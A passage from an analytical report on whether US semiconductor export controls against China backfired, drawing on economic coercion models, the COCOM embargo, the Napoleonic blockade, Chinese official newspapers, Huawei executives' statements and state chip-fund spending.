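Home output is higher with controls from year 1, but total supply is lower until some point between years 10 and 11. In year 5, Chinese production is three times what it would be without controls, while China's supply of computing power is less than half, so critics and defenders of the controls could both cite accurate figures. Chips also last for several years, so past shortages continue to matter. If China could keep using every chip it bought or made, the stock it had built up since the controls began would not catch up with what it would have had without them until year 13.

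The crossover date depends mainly on how much China makes at the start and how much the controls raise its growth rate. If imports stopped entirely, home output would have to grow from a tenth of the uncontrolled total to all of it, gaining on that total by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, each year. That takes ln(10)/ln(1.25), or about 10.3 years. The 30 units of remaining imports barely change the answer, because home output is much larger by then.

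The crossover is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 35 percent a year instead of 50, it comes between years 19 and 20. If the controls don't raise the growth rate at all, the crossover never comes. Growth of 50 percent a year is also a demanding assumption, since output would have to grow almost 58-fold in ten years.

### Market size, distance and tightness

A large home market helps a country under controls. Most of the cost of a new chip or machine is research, which a company must pay for whether it sells ten units or ten thousand. A toolmaker in a small country could not recover that cost from domestic plants alone, even if those plants had no other supplier. China is one of the few countries whose own demand could support several makers of most kinds of chip equipment.

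Denying technology is less likely to speed up a rival that is far from the technological frontier. If the domestic machine is nearly good enough, customers can switch at a modest cost, and their orders pay for the remaining improvements. If no domestic machine exists, a ban creates demand that nobody can meet. If China started in the example with 30 units of home output and 70 of imports instead of 10 and 90, and the other assumptions stayed the same, total supply would recover between years 4 and 5. The same controls can therefore backfire for a tool that Chinese firms already make fairly well and succeed for one they can't yet make.

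The frontier is also moving, so Chinese firms must improve faster than Nvidia to narrow the gap. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI work, has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a Chinese chip that matched Nvidia's best today would be only a quarter as fast as Nvidia's best in under three years.

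Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a game-theoretic model by Jiho Yoon and coauthors in which very strict controls can backfire and very lax ones are easy to evade. Under lax controls, buyers can still get the foreign product, so domestic suppliers gain little protection. Strict controls deny buyers more but leave them no choice but to finance a domestic replacement. The best policy for the country imposing the controls would then lie in between, perhaps selling chips good enough to keep Chinese buyers loyal but not good enough to match the leader.

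The Trump administration's approval of H200 sales followed roughly this logic. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that changes to the US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At Nvidia's pace of improvement, that would cut the gap from about six and a half years to about two and a half. But the in-between policy works only if China buys the chips, and Beijing has restricted H200 imports.

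How soon Washington needs results also matters. In the invented example, the controls succeed for a government that expects the next five years to decide who leads in AI, but fail for one that cares about year 15. For planning purposes, Ansari assumes that the leverage from concentrated chip manufacturing could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. The earlier date reflects both new chip plants and new methods of spreading AI training across many sites. These dates fall a decade or so after the 2022 controls, which is also when the example's crossover would occur.

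### Models of economic coercion

Economists have begun to model what happens when a government uses its trading partners' dependence against them. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models one dominant country, the hegemon, and many smaller ones. Its main example is financial services such as payment systems. Banks everywhere can combine the hegemon's global service with one from their own country. The global service works better as more banks around the world use it, and each home service works better as more local banks do.

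Every country's government first chooses its taxes, subsidies and restrictions. The hegemon then threatens to cut foreign banks off from a service unless they accept its demands, which can include payments, changes in whom they trade with or political concessions. A target will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than losing the service. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what the target earns with the service and what it could earn without it.

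If the smaller countries do nothing to protect themselves, the hegemon draws them too far into its system, their home services shrink, and its threats become stronger. If they can protect themselves, each one does best in the basic model by subsidizing its home service and completely shutting out the hegemon's. Each government ignores the harm this does to other users of the global service. The result is complete fragmentation, and every country is worse off than it would have been with neither coercion nor defenses against it. The hegemon can avoid this by committing in advance to limit its threats. Other countries then stay in its network, and it ends up with more power than it would have had without that commitment.

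The model also explains why a poor substitute can be worth a great deal. Clayton and colleagues emphasize that a hegemon loses much of its power if its share of an input falls from 95 to 85 percent. The arithmetic is easy to see with the kind of production function they use, which has a constant elasticity of substitution (a measure, written ε here, of how readily buyers switch between inputs). If a buyer spends a share *s* of its budget for the input on the hegemon's version, losing that version multiplies the cost of the input by

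(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)),

as long as ε is above 1 and other prices stay the same. With ε set at 3 for illustration, a cutoff multiplies costs by about 4.5 at a share of 95 percent, by 2.6 at 85 percent and by 2 at 75 percent. The first ten points of diversification reduce the damage about three times as much as the next ten. For China, this suggests that the first usable domestic substitute for an ASML machine would weaken American leverage more than later improvements to it, even if the first version were slow and expensive.

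Chips have the large economies of scale that the model requires. But the hegemon in the model wants to keep selling in return for concessions, whereas the United States has mostly tried to keep advanced chips from China. Washington's use of chip-design software in its 2025 bargaining over rare earths fits the model better. The model also assumes many small countries, and China is far too large to be one of them. The model is most useful for explaining why Beijing might pay for substitutes before anyone cuts it off, which Copeland's theory also explains.

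A hegemon can also prepare for a conflict. O'Connor (2024) describes a model he built with John Sturm Becko, *Strategic (Dis)Integration*, in which a country expects to use trade as leverage in a future dispute and chooses its industrial and trade policies in peacetime. If it can credibly threaten trade taxes during the dispute, it has no reason to subsidize its own industry beforehand. Its peacetime trade policy should encourage the other country to invest in ways that make that country's prices more sensitive to a loss of trade. Applied to the United States and China, the model supports more trade in both directions, especially in consumer goods.

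That result counts against the usual case for decoupling, because a country that has stopped trading with its rival can no longer threaten to cut off trade. It is weaker evidence against the chip controls, since cheap consumer goods build dependence without adding much to a rival's military or technological strength, while an advanced accelerator helps its buyer immediately.

*Strategic Resilience*, by Becko and O'Connor, models a small country facing a larger partner that is willing to use trade taxes to reward or punish it. They find that the small country's best industrial policy depends on how far the two governments disagree about the concessions at stake. Even when the governments disagree strongly, the small country subsidizes capital mainly to improve the prices at which it trades over time. A country under pressure may therefore subsidize industry for reasons other than defending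 against that pressure, which is also why it is hard to tell industrial policy from balancing.

The strongest formal case for containment comes from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Great Game* (2026), which models the United States and China as two hegemons. Each has an upstream product, such as chips, and a downstream industry, such as AI, that uses chips from both countries. Each sells its downstream product abroad and can threaten to withdraw it. The two countries first decide how much to restrict upstream sales to each other, then make demands on third countries.

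American chip sales to China earn money, but they also make Chinese AI cheaper. Third countries with a good Chinese alternative have less to fear from an American cutoff. Containment is worthwhile when the two countries' AI products are close substitutes and third countries find the American product relatively attractive, because Washington then gains more in power than it loses in chip sales. If the products hardly compete, Washington does better by selling the chips. Economies of scale make containment more effective, since a Chinese AI industry with fewer sales also has higher unit costs.

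But the model cannot show controls backfiring by speeding up a rival. Clayton and colleagues give each hegemon a fixed stock of its upstream product and assume that the downstream industry uses American and Chinese chips in fixed proportions. Chinese AI firms cannot replace American chips with Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers cannot expand or learn. These simplifications keep the mathematics manageable but rule out the response that critics of the controls expect.

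*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* allows the target to develop a domestic alternative and finds that restraint can preserve power, while *The Great Game* holds the target's chip supply fixed and finds that containment can be worthwhile. The models differ in other ways, but for the chip controls, much depends on how strongly Chinese production responds to losing American supply. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study Chinese firms after a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. They argue that models of this kind should allow for innovation in the target country, which can erode the hegemon's leverage and give both sides more reason to separate.

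### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The longest test of technology denial against a great power began in 1949, when the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of goods not to sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced machine tools. A related body, ChinCom, applied controls to China. COCOM was not based on a treaty and lasted until 1994.

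Denying technology does not reliably speed up a rival. Soviet computing fell further behind under Western embargo. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. This was the kind of emulation Waltz expected, but it left Soviet engineers following an outdated design.

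Estimates of how much COCOM held back the Soviet military are cautious. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging a program he had run, and soon afterward the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. A lead of that length would matter more today. At the pace of Nvidia's recent chips, performance grows about 2.6-fold in two years and about 11-fold in five.

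Some restricted technology also got past the embargo. In 1987 American analysts found unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines, which made the submarines quieter and harder to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machinery to make the propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union obtained many important technologies through smuggling, espionage and third countries, and fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb them or spread them into civilian use.

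The planned economy also lacked the incentives that a ban is supposed to create. The state told factories what to buy, so Soviet computer plants already had guaranteed customers, and these plants had never faced much foreign competition. COCOM therefore gave them little extra protection while making Western components and machines harder to get. A plant manager who met the production target had no strong reason to improve the product.

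Chinese chip firms compete with one another, sell abroad and can profit by taking business from a foreign supplier, so they are much better placed to benefit from a ban than Soviet firms were. *Hard Then, Harder Now* similarly argues that Chinese firms are absorbing restricted technology and innovating with it. The Soviet failure is therefore weak evidence that China will fail.

In other respects, the current controls closely resemble COCOM's. Both depend on allies who would often prefer to sell, and both have grown. A 1976 Pentagon report argued for controlling design and manufacturing knowledge as well as finished products, much as Washington later extended its controls from chips sold to China to the tools for making them. One advantage of the current controls, which COCOM mostly lacked, is that only a few firms supply the most important equipment. Soviet buyers could look for a machine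 tool in several countries, but only ASML makes EUV machines.

Whether COCOM worked also depends on its purpose. The embargo may have helped preserve a Western lead, but the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades with technology that was usually a few years old. China could likewise remain a dangerous military rival with older technology.

### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

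The best historical evidence for the backfire mechanism comes from cotton spinning, a far simpler industry than chips. Around 1800 Britain led the world in mechanized spinning, and French spinners struggled to compete with cheap British yarn. During the Napoleonic Wars, fighting at sea disrupted trade between the two countries, and in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the territory he controlled. Réka Juhász (2018) compared parts of the French Empire that gained different amounts of protection from British competition as a result. The cost of trade with Britain rose much more in the north, which had traded easily across the Channel, than in the south, where goods could still arrive by roundabout routes.

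Juhász found that regions with more protection increased their mechanized spinning capacity more. These regions still had more mechanized spinning decades after the war, and higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century. Liu and colleagues cite the result as a historical parallel to their own findings on China.

Comparing regions makes it less likely that a national trend, such as Napoleon's industrial policy, explains the difference. But the comparison shows only where spinning grew faster, not whether France as a whole had more or cheaper yarn during the blockade, because some of the growth may have come at the expense of less protected regions. French buyers probably had to pay higher prices to support the new industry, much as Chinese AI developers sometimes have to use worse chips.

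The blockade kept out British competition but left French spinners with most of what they needed to produce. British law restricted the export of textile machinery, but French workshops could already build spinning machines, partly with the help of British mechanics who had moved to France. Raw cotton became more expensive but still arrived. The comparison is fair for Chinese firms that make etching tools or older types of chips, because they had working products when the controls began. It is poor for the most advanced chips, because the controls also cut off the machines, software and foreign plants that a Chinese producer would use.

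Who closed the market also matters. Napoleon shut out British yarn himself, while Washington has stopped American companies from selling to China. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are closer to what Napoleon did. If Huawei's accelerators gain customers because of those restrictions, the growth is partly a result of Chinese protection, and attributing all of it to the American controls would overstate how far they backfired.

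## What Chinese policy documents and state newspapers show about motive and timing

China's leaders have to explain their priorities to millions of officials, and they do much of this in print, including in newspapers the Communist Party controls. These texts can help scholars judge whether Beijing feared a foreign cutoff or only wanted a profitable industry, which they can't tell from factories alone. The party's plans, laws and speeches are also dated, so scholars can compare their timing with that of American measures.

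### Counting words in official newspapers

For *Driven to Self-Reliance* (2025), Tan, Dallas and colleagues collected 482,220 articles published between 2005 and 2021 from a database of more than 650 Chinese newspapers. Each article has "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in its title. The team kept only newspapers that the database covered throughout those years, so that the addition of new papers would not be mistaken for a change in tone. It also excluded articles that mentioned COVID-19 or vaccines.

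A research assistant then read technology articles in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, and picked out notable terms. The team grouped "information security", "network security" and "data sovereignty" under technology security, and "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research" and "technological independence and strengthening" under decoupling. A chokepoint is a technology that foreigners could withhold, and the Chinese expression evokes a hand around the neck. Finally, the team measured how common each group of terms was month by month.

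Use of the security terms jumped after June 2013, when *The Guardian* began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed how American technology companies had helped the agency spy on foreigners. The terms stayed more common in later years than before the leaks. Use of the decoupling terms jumped in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and spiked again when Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. References to "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" leveled off and declined from 2018.

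The articles make the connection to American actions explicit. In April 2018 a writer in *Science and Technology Daily*, which the science ministry runs, compared relying on foreigners for core technology to begging for alms. The *Study Times*, which the Central Party School publishes mainly for party officials, called the ZTE ban the biggest alarm for China's industrial and technological security since the economic reforms began. A year later, an *Economic Information News* writer said that China could no longer trade access to its market for foreign technology, which had been the bargain behind decades of joint ventures.

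Before 2018, decoupling came up only occasionally, and mostly in newspapers that specialized in security. Afterward, general dailies and newspapers on economics and industry also wrote about it. The security terms had spread similarly after the Snowden leaks. This pattern suggests a campaign from above, since editors of such different newspapers would be unlikely to change their vocabulary in the same month by chance.

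The choice of search terms probably exaggerates the jumps, because someone who picks phrases after the event tends to choose those that became fashionable, as "chokepoint" did. But that would not explain why the rise began in April 2018. A harder problem is that Washington also published a long list of Chinese goods for new tariffs that month, so some of the alarm may have been about trade in general. Still, many of the articles mention ZTE by name, so the ban was probably at least a large part of the reason.

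### From slogans to committees

To check that the newspapers reflected real changes in policy, Tan and colleagues also counted documents from the party's Central Committee, the national legislature and the State Council. Mentions of "network security" rose after the Snowden disclosures, and mentions of "chokepoint" and "whole-of-nation system" rose from 2018. In a whole-of-nation system, the government, companies, laboratories and researchers all work toward one national goal. Chinese officials have long associated the phrase with the atomic bomb and Olympic sport.

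In February 2014, the party also put a new leading group, chaired by Xi Jinping, in charge of network security. Until then, the police, the intelligence service, the industry ministry, the armed forces and several smaller bodies had competed for authority over it. An industry ministry official said later that year that the Snowden affair had raised the importance of network security to a new height. A network security law followed in 2016.

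The response to the ZTE ban was faster. In May 2018, one month after the ban, party leaders at the science ministry told officials to identify the main chokepoint technologies and work through them systematically. Within two weeks of the Huawei listing in May 2019, Chinese officials had proposed some of the legal measures against foreign sanctions that Beijing adopted in 2020 and 2021. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that Beijing was surprised, because a government that had expected American coercion would have updated its laws earlier.

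Later documents applied the word "chokepoint" to seeds, farm machinery and deep-sea exploration. China may well depend on other countries in all these fields, but agencies also had an obvious reason to use the word for their own projects, because leaders wanted to fund work on chokepoints. The number of documents that use the word is therefore better evidence of what the leadership cared about than of how many real dependencies it had found.

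### Why the change was sudden

Tan and colleagues begin their explanation with disagreement inside the Chinese government. The state planning commission and the armed forces tended to distrust foreign technology, while the commerce and foreign ministries wanted the benefits of an open economy. None of them could know exactly how risky China's dependence was, because a modern product contains layers of other companies' technology and no single agency understands them all.

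A knowledge shock can settle such an argument. Tan and colleagues use the term for an unexpected event that reveals something important about the dangers or benefits of depending on others. The ZTE ban threatened the survival of a large, partly state-owned company, and every agency could see why. Leaders could then point to ZTE when they told the agencies to change course. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether officials in the more open ministries changed their minds or lost influence.

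They use the timing to argue against two other explanations. The balance of power between China and the United States shifts over years, so it should not produce a jump within a month. Xi's rise to power also fits the timing badly, because he became party leader in November 2012 and the newspapers' language did not change right away. In March 2013 he was still urging officials to use foreign as well as Chinese scientific resources. His speeches began to stress network security only that August, after the first Snowden documents appeared.

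The argument about power damages realism less than it seems to. Waltz never claimed to predict when a state would respond, and a structural realist could say that the ZTE ban made Beijing notice how much power Washington already had. But China imported so many chips that much of this power was already hard to miss. It was more surprising, in April 2018, that Washington would use its position to bring a major Chinese company to a halt. The ban revealed something about Washington's intentions, so the jump fits Walt's theory of threats and Copeland's theory of trade expectations better than a theory of power alone.

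Information about American intentions is hard to separate completely from information about American power. When Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips in 2020, Chinese officials learned something new about American intentions, and also about American power, since they found out how many factories outside the United States relied on American tools.

The case against Xi as the cause is strong for 2013 but weaker for 2018. By then he had led the party for more than five years, and the legislature had removed the limit on presidential terms in March 2018, one month before the ZTE ban. He could therefore turn an American sanction into a national campaign more easily than his predecessors could have. The Snowden affair and the chip controls also gave him a reason to centralize authority, which he may have wanted to do anyway. Tan and colleagues accept that Xi's goal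 of national rejuvenation shaped the response, and describe the two influences as working together.

### An older aim with a new priority

The Chinese term for self-reliance, *zili gengsheng*, means roughly "revival through one's own efforts". Mao Zedong used it in 1935, when the Communists were sheltering from the Nationalist army in a poor part of northwestern China. The Nationalists used it too, and in 1944 their party newspaper described economic self-reliance as a precondition for accepting foreign investment.

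Chinese leaders have usually treated self-reliance as compatible with foreign trade and investment. Zhou Enlai, Mao's premier, said in 1962 that a self-reliant country did not have to make everything itself and should buy what it needed to develop faster. Deng Xiaoping used the same word in the 1980s while inviting foreign companies into China. This flexibility has been politically useful because a leader can change direction without admitting that an earlier one was wrong. It also means that readers can learn little from a speech praising self-reliance unless the speaker explains what China should stop buying.

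Xi had given such an explanation well before the ZTE ban. In his first term, he called China's reliance on foreigners for core technology its greatest hidden danger. Yet in the autumn of 2018, he told workers at a state-owned machinery maker in the northeast that foreign restrictions were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance", as Segal (2021) recounts in *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance*. The chip guidelines of 2014 and Made in China 2025 show that China was already pursuing self-reliance before those restrictions.

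Those earlier plans may still have had something to do with American pressure. The State Council issued its chip guidelines in June 2014, a year after the first Snowden documents and four months after Xi took charge of network security. Liu Jinghua, a former colonel in the Chinese army, later said that the disclosures had made China feel insecure about using American components. If that fear influenced the chip guidelines, China had begun to balance against an American threat four years before the ZTE ban. This would support Walt's theory but weaken the claim that export controls provoked China's drive for its own chips. The size of the chip import bill could also explain the guidelines on its own, and the newspaper study cannot be used to tell which explanation is right because none of its search terms concerns chips specifically.

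The main change after 2018 was that leaders gave self-reliance more importance and were willing to sacrifice more for it. When Xi presented the 13th Five-Year Plan, which set the government's economic priorities for 2016–20, he connected technology with national security once, in terms taken from Made in China 2025. When he presented the 14th plan (2021–25), he said that security was a prerequisite for development. Segal notes that the 14th plan was the first to describe self-reliance in science and technology as a strategic support for national development. The plan also raised the target for basic research from 6 percent of research spending to more than 8 percent, an investment that takes many years to produce results.

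American pressure also made it easier to get companies to cooperate. Segal writes that private technology firms had often ignored or resisted official requests to use "secure and controllable" Chinese products, because the best parts were often American. After the controls, buying Chinese protected them from a cutoff. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, recommended in 2023 that Beijing build on this, arguing that American controls would make it easier to persuade Chinese chip companies to buy from one another. Lu wanted this backfire mechanism to work, but was recommending a policy and had not measured a result.

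Beijing has also sought to make other countries depend on China. In 2020 the leadership adopted the "dual circulation" strategy, which aimed to develop the home market and make China less vulnerable to foreign suppliers while keeping foreign trade. Xi argued that foreign dependence on Chinese supply chains gave the country a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability". Waltz's view that states avoid dependence accounts for the effort to rely less on foreign suppliers, but not for the effort to make other countries rely on China. That second effort is closer to Washington's policy of keeping rivals dependent on goods it could withhold.

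### After the 2022 controls

The newspaper study ends in December 2021, ten months before Washington extended the chip controls to the whole of China, so it omits the event that could best distinguish a knowledge shock from a threat. The new controls were far more threatening than the ZTE ban of April 2018, but Beijing should have learned less from them because it already knew that Washington was willing to cut off Chinese companies. If the language of self-reliance rose more sharply after October 2022 than after the ZTE ban, that would favor Walt's theory over the idea that surprise drives the response.

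In March 2023, five months after those controls, the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee research policy. The science ministry gave up some of its duties to concentrate on coordination. In explaining the change, the State Council referred to "external containment and suppression", which ties it to the United States about as directly as a Chinese government document is likely to. But Beijing usually reorganizes the government in the spring after a party congress, and a congress had met in October 2022, so American pressure is more likely to have influenced the content of the reorganization than its date.

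Chinese leaders did not soften their language when Washington loosened some of the controls in 2025. That April, Xi told a Politburo study session on AI that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. In October, in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), the Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect this persistence, and Copeland could attribute it to Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip.

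The tone of the newspapers changed over the same years. In 2018 their writers had warned that foreigners could strangle Chinese industry. By June 2025, industry figures were telling *China Daily* that American restrictions were speeding up China's progress (Ma, 2025, *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs*). Wang Yong, who directs Peking University's center for American studies, made the same argument in a *Global Times* commentary, *Restricting China Ends in "America Choking America"* (2026). He wrote that the controls might hurt Chinese companies in the short term but would push China to solve its technical problems faster.

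Whether or not this message is true, Beijing can use it to reassure Chinese investors and to tell Washington that the controls are pointless, so Beijing's actions are more informative. It has bargained for American chip-design software but restricted imports of the H200, a finished chip. A government that wanted to strengthen its own chipmakers would do both, because design software helps those companies while the H200 competes with their products. This suggests that Chinese leaders see some of the controls as harmful and others as protection they would be willing to provide themselves.

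### Executives who thank Washington

Huawei's leaders have made the most quoted statements about the effect of the controls. In May 2026 the company presented logic folding, a chip design method in which engineers divide a processor's circuits between two layers and bond the layers with millions of connections. This shortens the distance signals travel. Huawei hopes the method will compensate for its lack of EUV machines.

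Someone asked Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, how the company had come up with the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. Xu answered that Huawei would not have done it if the United States had not forced the company, the industry and the country. He then thanked the United States for enabling China's chip supply chain "to truly grow". The fullest English account, TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*, appeared on June 3 and relied on a post on the Chinese platform Weixin, so the English wording is a translation of a secondhand report.

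Xu's statement about logic folding is credible, because he knows why Huawei chose it and a colleague gave a similar account. He Tingbo, who runs the company's chip business, said in May that Huawei would "not necessarily" have taken this path if it could still buy the best EUV machines. She added that losing the choice had made Huawei confront a problem ten years early that every chipmaker would eventually face. *The Tau Law Finally Draws Its Sword* (Zhu 2026) reports her remarks and the response of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that TSMC had had the technology for ten years. Huang has an interest in belittling a competitor. But even if He Tingbo is right, her account would show that the controls changed Huawei's route without establishing that Huawei now makes better chips than it would have otherwise.

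Xu's broader claim about the whole supply chain deserves more caution because Huawei has an interest in making it. Huawei gains customers when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, and a story of success despite the controls appeals to Chinese buyers and officials. If Washington thought the controls had backfired, it might also relax them, and Huawei could regain suppliers it lost in 2020. Other executives who praise the controls have similar interests. In Phoenix Finance's *The West Has Driven Chinese Chips into the Desert* (2026), Yu Zongqiang, chairman of the Chinese chip inspection toolmaker Dongfang Jingyuan, called the blockade painful in the short term but good in the long term. His company competes with the foreign toolmakers that the controls keep out.

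Xu gave American readers a different account in a November 2026 essay for *Time*. He traced Huawei's Ascend chips to a research organization the company set up in 2011, and dated its AI work to 2016. He also recalled that Huawei paid IBM nearly $600 million between 1997 and 2006 for advice that transformed how it developed products. By this account, Huawei had the people and methods to make AI chips before Washington restricted it, and had acquired some of those methods from an American company. The two accounts are compatible if the controls mainly gave Huawei more customers for a product it was already developing.

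The same executives have openly acknowledged that the controls hurt them. At Huawei's conference in Shanghai in autumn 2026, Xu told reporters that Chinese manufacturing still held back Huawei's individual chips, and that Ascend sales depended on how many chips the company could supply. Demand was no longer the main problem, he said in remarks published in Jiemian News's *Huawei's Xu Zhijun*. Yu Chengdong, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said in September that the company had largely freed itself from American technology. But he also said that it had resumed making smartphone chips in China only in 2023, according to ITHome's *Yu Chengdong Says Huawei Has Overcome Many Difficulties Since 2019* (2026). That was about three years after it lost access to TSMC.

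A company usually has reason to hide its weaknesses, so its admissions of weakness are more believable than its boasts. But Huawei may sometimes have reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Ma reported that in June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that the United States overstated the company's achievements and that its individual chips were still a generation behind. Huang had just told an interviewer that Huawei's chips now competed with Nvidia's best, a comparison that could have encouraged Washington to tighten the controls.

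By late 2026 Ren was more cheerful. He asked *The New York Times* to pass his thanks to Trump and said the crackdown had turned Huawei into "a company of our own country", according to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). He did not have to compare this Huawei with one that had kept TSMC as its manufacturer. Before the controls, Huawei was among the few firms that could afford to design chips for the most advanced processes, and it might have continued to improve without being forced to.

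## State funds, purchasing orders and talent programs

The money Beijing spends on chip plants and signing bonuses, or makes its companies spend, is better evidence of balancing than what its newspapers print or Huawei's executives say when they thank Washington. Such statements require almost no money. Spending is evidence only of effort, however, since a government can spend a great deal on chips and get few good ones.

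### How the chip fund works

The Big Fund is an investment company that uses its shareholders' capital to buy shares in chip companies. A management firm picks the companies, and the fund often invests alongside a fund owned by the city or province where a plant will be built. The Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank financed the first phase, which raised $21 billion and reached at least 3,000 organizations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. China Tobacco, the state cigarette monopoly, and the phone operator China Mobile also contributed. For the third phase, China's six largest state banks pledged about a third of the capital.

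The Big Fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants, which they would not have to repay. It can later sell those shares and invest the proceeds in other companies. It began selling some of its early holdings around the end of 2019.

An investment can still contain a subsidy. Suppose a private investor would want a 10 percent annual return to put $1 billion into a risky chip plant, and the fund accepts 2 percent. The plant then gets a benefit worth about $80 million a year that appears in no subsidy budget. Outsiders can only guess at the real figure, because they don't know what return a private investor would have demanded, or whether one would have invested at all.

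| Phase | Size | Compared with China's GDP that year | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 2014 | 139 billion yuan ($21 billion) | 0.22 percent | Chip plants, with smaller sums for design, packaging and equipment |
| Second, October 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | 0.21 percent | Still mostly chip plants, with more promised for equipment and materials |
| Third, May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 0.25 percent | Equipment, materials and chips for AI |

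The state funds' shift toward equipment and materials matters more for balancing than their growth. A chip plant that relies on American and Dutch machines makes China richer but leaves it just as exposed to a cutoff in foreign supplies. Making etching tools and light-sensitive chemicals in China reduces that exposure, even if these products earn less for years.

### Whether spending rose above its earlier path

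In yuan, the second phase was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. Relative to China's growing economy, the second phase, which Beijing set up a year and a half after the ZTE ban, was slightly smaller than the first. The third was roughly a fifth larger than either of the earlier two by that measure. Even that may exaggerate the increase, because the third phase has 15 years to operate and the others had ten.

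The fund's phases came five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, which suggests that Beijing refills the fund when the previous money is committed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes an additional $40 billion in 2023, an early figure for what became the third phase, as a response to the October 2022 controls. But a new phase was due around then anyway, so the controls better explain its size and targets than its existence.

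*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Wessner, Howell and Shivakumar, CSIS) estimates total public funding since 2014 at $150 billion and compares it with the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act authorized in 2022. The three phases of the Big Fund come to less than $100 billion, and the third is far from spent, so much of the rest would have to come from local governments and other central programs. These sums are hard to add up because a city fund and the Big Fund may invest in the same company, and one state fund may invest in another, as the third phase did in January 2025 when it helped set up a 60-billion-yuan AI fund.

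Penny Pritzker, then US commerce secretary, used the same $150 billion figure in November 2016 for what China planned to spend on chips. Either China's spending has roughly matched a plan it made before any of the major controls, or people have been repeating an old forecast as if it were a running total. In either case, the figure cannot show that American pressure raised Chinese spending.

Smaller decisions fit American pressure more closely. In early 2023, the Big Fund's second phase committed 12.9 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) to the memory-chip maker YMTC, which Washington had put on the Entity List in December 2022. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that Huawei has received direct subsidies and tax incentives since it was listed in 2019. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation, which found that a Shenzhen city fund had helped Huawei obtain lithography machines through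 a network of suppliers since that year.

Tax relief also became more generous. China had given chip companies tax breaks since 2000. In August 2020, three months after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the State Council exempted qualifying producers of chips at 28 nanometers or finer from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Since 2023, chip companies have been able to deduct 220 yuan from their taxable income for every 100 yuan they spend on research.

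Provinces have also set targets. In January 2026, CSIS reports, Zhejiang's government announced that the province would design and make 7- to 3-nanometer chips, and equipment for those nodes, within five years. No Chinese company can buy the EUV machines that TSMC uses at 3 nanometers. Provincial officials gain favor in Beijing by announcing such targets and may have changed jobs before the deadline, so these plans are weaker evidence of effort than money already spent.

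The evidence suggests that China redirected its effort sharply after 2018 and increased its total effort more modestly. This is enough to count as balancing, but it gives less support to the idea that the controls set off a spending boom, because most of the boom was already under way.

### Failed plants and corrupt managers

Some of the money went to projects that failed. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, promised a chip plant costing well over $15 billion and hired a former TSMC research chief to run it. The company obtained one advanced ASML lithography machine and promptly pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The local government took over in late 2020, and the plant closed without making any commercial chips. The founders had almost no experience with semiconductors, but officials eager for their own chip plant either missed or ignored this.

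Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020. In May 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. In July 2022 party investigators announced that they were looking into Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and executives at the firm that managed the fund's investments.

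Most of the conduct behind these cases dates from before October 2022, so it is better evidence of the commercial rush into chips than of the response to the countrywide controls. Because of that conduct, the headline figures also overstate how much equipment and research China bought. China missed its own targets for the share of its chip needs met at home, which were 40 percent for 2020 and 70 percent for 2025. CSIS puts the 2025 share at about 30 percent.

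Beijing responded by arresting people and then creating a larger fund. An investor interested mainly in profit would have hesitated to put in another 344 billion yuan two years after investigators detained the manager. Beijing's persistence fits a security motive, though governments also keep failing programs alive because too many officials and companies depend on them.

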